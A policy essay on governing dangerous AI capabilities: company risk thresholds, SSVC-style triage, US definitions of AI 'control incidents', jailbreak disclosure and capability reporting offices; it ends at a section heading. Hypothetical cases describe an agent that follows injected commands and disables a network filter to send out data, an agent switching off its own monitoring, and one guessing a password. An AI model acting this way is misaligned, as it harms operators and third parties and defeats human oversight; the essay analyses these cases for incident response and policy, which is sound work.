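OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind has a set of "critical capability levels". The table gives Anthropic's thresholds as of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025. The safety case in the last row is a written argument,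 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Level | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | The same, plus safeguards during development |
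| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Filters and access controls on the model, and security against theft of its parameters |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model significantly helps people to make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Stronger protection than for CB-1 |
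| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Without extra safeguards, the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm (defined separately for each field) | Security for the parameters, and review of a safety case before release |

OpenAI's levels depend on how new the route to harm is, while Anthropic's depend on the weapon and, for CB-1, on how little training the user needs. A model might, for example, let an experienced laboratory produce a known pathogen in half the time. OpenAI might rate that model High because it amplifies an existing pathway, but the model would not reach CB-1 because the people it helps already have the skill. A government that ranked two companies' models by their labels could easily get the order wrong.

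The levels also cover different subjects. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It classes nuclear and radiological risks as "research categories", which do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and handles persuasion outside the framework. A statement from OpenAI that a model has crossed no threshold therefore does not cover nuclear weapons, although Executive Order 14110 listed them beside biological ones.

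The company itself also decides what "sufficiently" means. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Two companies could therefore adopt identical thresholds and release models with very different protections.

### A threshold crossed as a precaution

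Even one company's label can be hard to interpret. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. The company still tightened its controls, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's parameters. It also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold, the first model to do so.

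The August decision makes sense if missing a dangerous capability costs much more than restricting a harmless model. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *L* the loss if it does and nobody has restricted it, and *C* the cost of the restrictions. If the restrictions would prevent the loss, they are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

If the loss would be twenty times the cost of the restrictions, a probability above 5% is enough to justify them. A developer can therefore reasonably treat a model as Critical while believing that it probably isn't. OpenAI compared the step with its decision in June 2025 to strengthen safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

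The phrase "cannot rule out" could mean a 10% or a 70% chance that a model has a capability, and a defender would prepare differently for each. A shared reporting form could solve this with separate entries for the safeguards in force and the developer's confidence that the model has the capability.

The Critical threshold also varies with its wording. In the version reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model is Critical if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In September OpenAI described the capability as finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a hint every few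 hours would meet the September description but not the earlier requirement of no human intervention.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, and said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber use. The release was consistent with the framework, which requires stronger safeguards for Critical models but does not ban them. An outsider, though, could easily have taken "Critical" to mean that the model would not be released.

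The framework is also changing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone comparing models by level would need to know which edition of the framework applied to each.

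### Borrowing from software security

Software security had to rank dangers long before AI developers did. Its best-known tool, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives each software flaw a severity score of up to 10. An alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), ends in an instruction. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon developed it, and CISA uses a version of it. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers could automate its use and how an attack would affect public well-being. The answers lead through a decision tree to one of four results:

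- **Track:** repair the flaw in the normal cycle.
- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch the flaw more closely.
- **Attend:** bring in supervisors and repair it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** bring in senior leaders and repair it as soon as possible.

Advocates of a reporting system for dual-use capabilities have proposed standard terms and severity levels for AI. Developers and officials would agree on which attributes of a capability matter to a decision, what values each can take, and what actions follow. NIST, the standards body that houses CAISI, would lead the work with developers, security agencies and outside evaluators. Fewer reports would lack essential facts if they all used a common form. Company staff would use agreed thresholds to decide what to report, and officials would use them to decide when to alert a superior immediately.

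The advocates prefer SSVC to CVSS because CVSS scores are partly subjective and concentrate on technical severity. A score does not show, for example, how many organisations run the flawed software, so a hospital that learns of a flaw rated 8.1 still has to decide whether to patch it immediately. A single score would be even harder to defend for AI capabilities, since it would have to put help with a pathogen and help with a network break-in on one scale. One advantage of scores is that they can be used to rank a long queue of reports. If sixty reports are all rated "Attend" under SSVC, somebody still has to choose which to read first.

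Consider an invented model that can break into the control systems of water utilities, and an invented decision tree with four questions.

1. Has a second team reproduced the result? A government laboratory has. (If nobody had, the result would be Track\* until somebody tried.)
2. Can people without hacking skills use the capability? They can. (If only experts could, the final result would drop by one level.)
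3. Who can obtain it? Only the developer's staff have it now, but the laboratory expects a comparable open-weight model within six months.
4. How much harm could one attack do? The best estimate is about 100 deaths.

Because the first two answers are yes, the analyst reads the result directly from this grid:

| Who can obtain the capability | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
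| The developer only, for the foreseeable future | Track | Track\* | Attend |
| Outsiders within six months | Track\* | Attend | Act |
| Anyone now | Attend | Act | Act |

The six-month estimate puts the case in the middle row. Suppose two assessors use the grid and agree on every fact about the model, including the estimate of 100 deaths. One counts ten or more deaths as high harm, so she arrives at Act, and senior officials warn the utilities that day. The other counts 10 to 999 deaths as medium and only 1,000 or more as high, so he arrives at Attend, and a supervisor moves the repairs up the schedule. They would differ in the same way on any estimate from 10 to 999 deaths.

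SSVC's values are words such as "low" and "high", so an AI version that copied them without defining them would have this problem too. Numerical bands would solve it, but the standard would also have to specify whether assessors should rate the number of deaths an attack would cause, the expected number of deaths, or both. Suppose one capability creates a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, while another creates a 100% chance of an attack that kills 100. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases, so an assessor who multiplies by the probability will rate them the same, while an assessor who looks only at the size of the attack will rate the first far higher.

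If officials respond only to sudden leaps, they may never respond to small improvements that add up over many releases. With a decision tree, they can leave the capability at Track\* and answer its questions again after every release.

### When the agent is the source of the trouble

In the water-utility example, a person decides to attack. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published definitions for events in which an AI agent causes the trouble itself. According to the National Law Review's summary, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable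 risk of one.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" ("SI") in official communications and non-statutory documents. This makes a common vocabulary harder to reach, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and American statutes still refer to AI.

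The new definition fills a gap by covering the agent that breaks into a neighbouring firm's network unasked, which rules built around misuse miss. Because it does not require harm, it also covers an agent that switches off its own monitoring and does nothing else. In 2024, the OECD instead defined an AI incident by the harm that results, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Switching off the monitoring would therefore be an incident under the new definition but at most a hazard under the OECD's.

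CISA previously used a definition for a different purpose, in an exercise with AI companies. SecurityWeek reports that the exercise concerned events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of other systems it enables. Under that definition, the AI system is the target of an attack, while in a control incident it is the source. One event can fit both descriptions, for instance when an agent escapes its limits and compromises another company's AI service.

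### A hard case for "uninstructed"

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection (commands hidden in material the agent reads) or a backdoor planted in the model. This distinguishes between an agent that departs from its task and one that an attacker has hijacked, and the two need different repairs.

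Suppose a company asks an agent to collect prices from suppliers' websites. One page contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the company's own price list to an outside address. The company's network filter blocks the transfer. The agent switches off the filter, which the hidden instructions didn't mention, and sends the list.

The injected commands told the agent to send the list, but nobody told it to switch off the filter, so that step is harder to classify. On a strict reading, the step was uninstructed and the event is a control incident. On a looser reading, the injection caused the whole sequence and the event is an ordinary cyberattack. The strict reading seems better because the event showed the company that its agent disables security controls that stand in its way, as well as following strangers' commands, and filtering out injected commands would fix only the second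 problem.

Vague orders from the operator raise a similar difficulty. If a manager tells an agent to get a file "whatever it takes" and the agent guesses a colleague's password, the manager has arguably authorised the method. The definition's reference to implicit policies helps, since most companies forbid password-guessing even when a request doesn't mention it. But investigators will still have to infer what the operator would have allowed, and an operator facing blame has a reason to remember its instruction as narrower than it was.

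In the first hours, responders often won't know whether an injection occurred. It would be sensible to report such an event as a suspected control incident until an investigation establishes the correct label. This is compatible with the agencies' guidance that organisations should keep tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did and have people verify the key facts.

### What the October document asks for

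The definitions come with ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They may also apply to deployers. The practices include scoring the severity of incidents, running drills, and voluntarily reporting control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA after meeting legal reporting duties. The agencies want these reports to describe and explain the unsanctioned actions as well as list the compromised systems.

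In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company criticises both the definition and the choice of audience. By his account, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the guidance was not addressed to them. He also objects that the definition leaves out prompt injections and backdoors.

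He sells security services to potential victims. His complaint about the audience is somewhat overstated, because the practices tell developers to notify affected third parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. His objection to the definition is stronger, because a company whose data an agent has leaked needs help whether or not an attacker hijacked the agent, and it may be the last to learn whether that happened.

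NIST may cover the omitted cases in a planned update to its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plans follow a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, recommendations discussed there included consistent terms for classifying incidents and common reporting formats.

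Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. A dual-use capability found in testing fits information sharing better because no incident has occurred yet, although its discovery may be more urgent than many incidents.

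### How much priority terminology deserves

Experts support common terms but do not rank them very high. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda based on structured interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. The results were then refined in a workshop, and participants scored possible areas of work for importance and cost-effectiveness.

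The agenda includes "harmonized terminology" under its theme of strategic foundations, but the topic ranked outside the top ten areas for importance and the top six for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first for importance, and a shared hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Systems for sharing information and incident reports ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

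Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, the contractor that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. They disclose that Irregular could gain a larger market for its services from wider AI security standards, red-teaming specifications and auditing protocols, and that its researchers helped design the study's method. Another author co-founded a firm that sells monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

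A company that sells assessments would probably benefit from more standards, so its interests are a good reason for caution about the high rank of red-teaming specifications, which came second for cost-effectiveness. They cast less doubt on the modest rank of terminology. The ranking draws on just over 20 experts, so small differences mean little. It may also undervalue terminology, because people who want incident reports to circulate may not think of the vocabulary as a separate project until two agencies receive reports they can't compare.

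### Standardising the report before the verdict

Some proposals would standardise only how developers describe their tests. The best developed is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with model examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders to judge published reports, which often contain too little information to assess their quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025, all written before the standard existed.

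The uplift trial by Hong and colleagues shows why such details matter. Its finding of "no significant difference" is easier to interpret once readers know that nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks and that the filters were off. A reporting standard requires developers to disclose such facts, but it does not determine whether the result should count as High, CB-1 or neither. Two developers could therefore fully satisfy STREAM and still set different thresholds.

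General risk-management standards also let developers decide how much risk is unacceptable. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt two such standards, ISO/IEC 23894 (the international guidance on AI risk) and NIST's framework, to large models. They tell each organisation to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and document its reasons. This makes a company's choices easier to examine but doesn't make them comparable with a rival's. Between the 2023 and 2025 versions, they also replaced most uses of "general purpose AI systems" with "GPAI/foundation models" to make clear that they meant the underlying models more than the products built on them.

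Such changes support the main objection to common terms, which is that they can fix definitions too early in a young science. OpenAI began rewriting its framework sixteen months after the last major update. If a law had adopted the 2025 thresholds, developers might now be testing against definitions that OpenAI had abandoned. Common categories can also lead developers to overlook the same dangers. When every developer designs its own tests, one may look for a danger that the others missed, but an official list reduces the incentive to look beyond it. Even voluntary terms can quickly become difficult to change. The National Law Review expects the October definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, and the parties to a five-year contract will not want the definitions to change every year.

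The objection is strongest against fixed tests and capability thresholds, where the science changes fastest. It is much weaker against a common report format, because a rule that developers must state the number of attempts, the safeguards in force and who did the testing will not go out of date as models improve. The four SSVC actions should also last, since they describe the options open to officials, which don't depend on what models can do. The harm bands fall in between. They rest on a political judgement about how many deaths warrant an emergency response, which better testing cannot settle.

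Standard-setters could therefore fix the report format, the actions and rough harm bands now, and give the capability thresholds a version number and an expiry date. McCaslin and colleagues similarly call STREAM a starting point and expect to update it as the science matures. Developers should remain free to run any test, provided they also report a danger that fits no category. Officials would still have some disagreements about whether a model is Critical, but two who agree that an attack could kill 100 people would not send different warnings because they read "high" differently.

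## Reporting a capability to those who can act on it

Common terms don't help officials much if reports never reach them. In 2024 the United States required the largest developers to tell the Commerce Department about certain test results, but a contractor or university researcher who found something alarming had no obvious office to call. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal published that year by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a system in which the people who can respond learn of such findings before the public does. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) condenses the proposal into a plan for Congress.

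The proposal draws on desk research and interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The researchers revised the proposal in response to the interviewees' criticism, so the interviews were not an independent test of it.

The researchers found four gaps, in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence. Existing tests missed some of the risks that worried experts, and a test built for one company's model often didn't work on another's. People had many reasons to keep a finding to themselves. No office had the mandate and staff to sort reports and pass them on. No agency was clearly responsible for responding to some dangers, especially models that deceive people or act on their own. The researchers assume that evaluation will improve, and their proposal concentrates on the other three gaps.

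The system has three roles, which are finder, coordinator and defender. A finder is whoever first identifies a dual-use capability, such as a developer's staff, a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder reports to a coordinator, an office that judges how urgent the report is and sends it to the defenders who can reduce the danger. Finders can also report capabilities that would help defenders in the same way.

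Kraprayoon and colleagues focused on capabilities because a report about a capability can arrive before anyone is hurt. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) instead builds on incident rules in other security-critical sectors. Developers would write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and notify an agency of incidents, and the agency would then help revise their safety procedures. An incident is easier to recognise than a capability, and it proves that the danger was real. But with a pandemic pathogen, the first incident could be catastrophic. A country could reasonably run both systems, using capability reports to decide what to prepare for and incident reports to learn which preparations failed.

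### One office for reports, several for the response

The proposal centralises reporting so that someone who discovers a capability, such as a model's ability to design toxins, does not have to guess which of a dozen agencies handles it. A single office can also write and improve one standard form, and developers have only one set of requirements to meet. Agencies could still accept reports directly.

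The response, by contrast, needs expertise that no single office could hold. Working groups of agencies, companies and civil-society organisations would each handle one kind of risk. The tentative leads include CISA for cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. The coordinator would send a report to a whole group at once, so every member would know who else was working on it. The United States already protects critical infrastructure in a similar way. The Department of Energy, for example, is responsible for the energy sector. If a capability fell outside every agency's remit, the coordinator would lead the response until it found a more suitable lead. A threat of hundreds of deaths or more would go to the President and the National Security Council.

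The coordinator is the weak point of this design. If it misjudges or delays a report, the defenders who rely on it stay uninformed. Its files would also be a valuable target for spies. Under the proposal, the coordinator would therefore need technical expertise, strict security, good relations with companies and agencies, and independence from both.

The full proposal found no obvious place for such an office. In their shorter plan, Kraprayoon and colleagues recommended BIS, the export-control bureau, which already received developers' reports and knew the industry. But a finder who fears having broken the export rules would then have to confide in the agency that administers them. Another candidate was the AI Safety Institute, partly because its parent body, NIST, is not a regulator. Now renamed CAISI, it would struggle to meet the condition of independence because of its reported ties to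 the White House. It has also lost staff, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of the Associated Press story.

### What the office would cost

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Staff would cost $6 million, at $400,000 a position. Technology would cost $1.5 million, outreach $300,000 and training $200,000.

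The volume is easy to check. The proposal expects most early reports to come from five to ten companies that test their models about four times a year, and it lists six kinds of capability. If every test of every kind produces a report, the companies will send

5 × 4 × 6 = 120 to 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 reports a year.

The lower end of the estimate therefore looks right. The total would reach 1,000 only if outsiders sent at least 760 reports or companies tested more often. Monthly testing is plausible now that developers release new versions of a model within weeks, and it would produce 360 to 720 reports.

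At 100 reports a year, each member of staff would handle about seven, at a cost of $80,000 per report; at 1,000, each would handle about 67, at $8,000 per report. One person can sort 67 reports a year, but could not also repeat the tests behind them. The budget is realistic only if other agencies verify the reports and have the money to do so. It would still be large for this field, at four-fifths of what CAISSI receives for all its work.

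### A cyber capability, step by step

The proposal illustrates the system with an invented case:

1. A developer tests a model partway through training and finds a leap in its ability to discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats.
4. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its deployment.
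5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to search critical systems for flaws, sector by sector, so that operators can patch them.
6. A year later, a hostile state builds a model of similar skill and attacks. It achieves very little, because the major flaws are gone.

The early steps are plausible. CISA has at least some capacity to verify such a result. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that the agency's vulnerability team used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw into one that lets an attacker run code remotely. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also resembled the fifth step, except that the company chose its own partners. A public coordinator might have identified operators that Anthropic didn't know.

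The ending is optimistic because it gives defenders a full year, whereas AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that critical systems contain 12,000 serious flaws and operators repair 1,000 a month. They would finish in the scenario's full year, but after four to seven months between 5,000 and 8,000 flaws would remain. Early reporting would still have helped, but the attack would do real damage, and how much would depend heavily on which flaws operators had repaired first.

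### How far the comparison with software flaws goes

The proposal borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and agrees to stay silent for a limited time, often a few months, while the vendor writes a patch. Then both publish. If the flaw affects several vendors, a neutral body can coordinate them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has done this since 1988, so that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

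A capability differs from a software flaw because nobody can patch it everywhere. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers could repair it by adding a missing check, and anyone who installed the update was safe from it. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview but could not stop other developers from building models with the same skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had completed. Jailbreaks fall between the two, because a developer can usually block one, but the same technique may work on a competitor's model.

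| What the finder has found | Who can fix it | Will it reappear elsewhere? | When publication is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | The vendor | In products that share the code | After the patch, or when the agreed period ends |
| A jailbreak | Each affected developer | Often, in models with similar safeguards | After the affected developers have blocked it |
| A dual-use capability | Nobody completely; defenders reduce the harm | Very probably, as other developers catch up | When defences are ready, or secrecy no longer gains time |

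A publication deadline works much less well for capabilities than for software flaws. A researcher who plans to publish a software flaw puts pressure on the one party that can fix it. A plan to publish a capability would put pressure on the model's developer, but hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers would have to make most of the repairs. A coordinator would need to set separate deadlines, perhaps a few days for the developer to secure the model and several months for those organisations to prepare.

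Other parts of software vulnerability disclosure carry over well to AI capabilities. Private notice still gives defenders a head start, and a neutral coordinator can still tell several affected parties at once. A standard reporting form is at least as useful for capabilities as for software. When a model can find software flaws, each flaw it finds can go through the ordinary disclosure process.

According to the proposal, defenders also have a head start if attackers don't know that a capability exists, or know but cannot get a model that has it. Anthropic gave up the first advantage when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and kept the second by restricting access. Secrecy therefore matters less for a closely guarded model than the analogy with software suggests. It matters far more for an open-weight model, which anyone who hears of the capability can download.

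### Why finders stay silent

A finder may have good reasons not to report. The table lists the main ones and the remedies that Kraprayoon and colleagues, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and other advocates of reporting have proposed.

| Reason for silence | Whom it deters | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A leak could expose trade secrets or damage a reputation | Developers | Exempt trade secrets from public-records requests; leave model design, training data and training methods out of reports |
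| A report could lead to a lawsuit or penalty | Developers and researchers | Legal protection for reports made in good faith |
| The finding may be secret or subject to export controls | Anyone who tests for weapons knowledge | A channel with clear rules on who may receive what |
| Sharing with rivals may break competition law | Developers | Official guidance or a limited exemption |
| A contract forbids disclosure | Employees, contractors and outside testers | Protection for whistleblowers; exceptions for governments and other affected developers |
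| Nobody is there to receive the report | Independent researchers | A public reporting form and staff to answer it |

The fear of leaks is the hardest to remove by legislation. Exempting files from public-records law prevents rivals from requesting them but doesn't protect them from theft. The proposal cites the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network as a precedent for its information clearinghouse. According to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, the network has since taken some of its systems offline after an intruder gained access, and the CIA and FBI have also suffered breaches. Collecting less information would help. The proposal would leave out training methods but include the computing power used, which officials could use to estimate how soon others might reproduce the capability.

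Liability can discourage developers from even keeping records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer's record of a danger might later help a plaintiff prove negligence, which gives the developer a reason to leave a report unanswered. Legal protection should therefore cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself. Otherwise, a developer could report a danger, do nothing about it and still escape liability.

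A careful researcher may break secrecy law without realising it. Someone who prompts a model for nuclear secrets and receives an accurate answer might face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, although it is unclear how those laws apply to an AI's output. Producing a controlled substance to check a model's recipe may also be a crime. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, identifies export-control law as another obstacle, because a laboratory that sends a weapons-related finding to the wrong recipient risks civil and criminal penalties. It is therefore legally safer for the laboratory to tell nobody.

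Competition law mainly affects exchanges between companies. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department assured firms that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually raise antitrust problems. That assurance may not cover information about capabilities, because a test result can reveal how good a rival's unreleased product is. Hersman suggests pooling anonymised data inside a central body, so that companies do not exchange it directly.

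Non-disclosure agreements can stop people from sharing what they find, even where a developer invites reports. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms from both programmes that forbid participants to disclose their findings without consent, in Anthropic's case even after the company has fixed the problem. A participant who learns that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Both authors have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting jailbreaks himself. In October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, redacted evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

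Anthropic has shown that less restrictive terms are workable, as its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement. Researchers may alert other affected companies and may publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure, because the programme followed official intervention over the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Fable 5. If they are right, other developers are unlikely to follow without similar pressure.

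### What the United States has built

The first American reporting system, set up under Executive Order 14110, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to BIS. The order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so its legal basis was open to challenge. BIS also had no mandate to coordinate, and it passed little information to other agencies. In June 2024 Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty. President Trump ended it within seven months by revoking the order.

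One suggested fallback is for developers to sign voluntary agreements with the government that set out how agencies may use the information and must protect it. Such agreements need no new law. But a developer with a particularly embarrassing result could decline to sign, and officials would not know what it had withheld.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry association, has also brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it to exchange data on jailbreaks, and to publish how much they use it. Until members publish this, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement is working. In July 2026, a group from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that gives independent researchers another way to report AI vulnerabilities by sending their reports into the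 CERT Coordination Center's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

The largest public effort is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws created under Executive Order 14409. When the White House (2026) launched it in July, the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws and ranking them by priority. It can coordinate repairs but mostly does not order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's overview, reported that by September the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department were managing it together.

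Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The obvious difficulty is the number of cases. According to MeriTalk, CISA official Jay Gazlay said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them. Even 200,000 would be 200 times the upper estimate of a capability coordinator's caseload. Gazlay added that most flaws can be safely ignored and that he needs proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act.

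Sending Gold Eagle the flaws that a model finds is different from reporting what the model can do. A developer could send it a thousand flaws in water-utility software without telling anyone that the model lets a novice exploit them. By late 2026 a developer could ask the NSA to assess a model's cyber skills, and could report an agent's uninstructed actions to CAISSI and the NSA. These channels are voluntary, and *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of August, the White House had not disclosed when companies would begin using the testing scheme. The coordination gap has therefore narrowed for cyber capabilities, but it remains wide for biological ones, which have no equivalent of Gold Eagle.

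Further changes may follow. A new interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

A government can also warn defenders without revealing a capability. On 2 December 2026 the US government urged operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for attackers who use AI, as part of a campaign to adopt encryption that resists quantum computers. *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, quotes the government as saying that AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published a statement in support. The quoted passages don't name a model or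 test result. Operators don't need that information to begin a standard upgrade, though they would probably want more evidence before shutting down a plant.

### Hersman's AI threat fusion centre

Some warnings are impossible to explain without classified information. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" for such warnings. She wrote in July 2026, after the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline for over two weeks. She thinks officials and the company had to improvise because they lacked shared facts and a standard process.

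Under the 2024 proposal, information flows mainly from finders to the government and then to defenders. Hersman wants it to flow both ways. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and new capabilities. Intelligence agencies would tell companies what real attackers are trying to do, so the companies could test for it and design better filters. The centre would also run classified evaluations itself. She would start with biology, because cyber defenders already have ways to share information.

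The centre would rely on a small core of people with security clearances. It would give others less sensitive versions of its reports, or brief them on a single matter. Companies would help govern the centre and could lend it staff. They would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information, and those that report in good faith would have legal protections.

Hersman also wants firewalls to stop anyone from using the shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Developers have reason to insist on this, since a company that expects a report to get its model taken offline will be slow to send it. But if a company reported a user who appeared to be planning a biological attack, a firewall that kept the data from the police would protect the suspect as well as the company. A better firewall would only stop a report from being used against the company that sent it, with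 an explicit exception for threats to life.

In the Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of CISA argues that sharing information requires neither a new agency nor a new statute. The piece cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brought AI companies, infrastructure operators and officials together. That is persuasive for cyber threats, where much of the information is unclassified. Hersman's case for a new body is stronger for biological and nuclear risks, which she argues existing structures lack the classified computers and cleared staff to handle. Some of the legal protections she proposes would probably need Congress to act in any case, as she acknowledges for export controls.

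Her centre could not replace a public reporting office. She expects the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens, which excludes many researchers who find dangerous capabilities. A university biologist would still need a public office to report to, and that office could pass the sensitive part of the report to the centre.

### Dividing the work between countries

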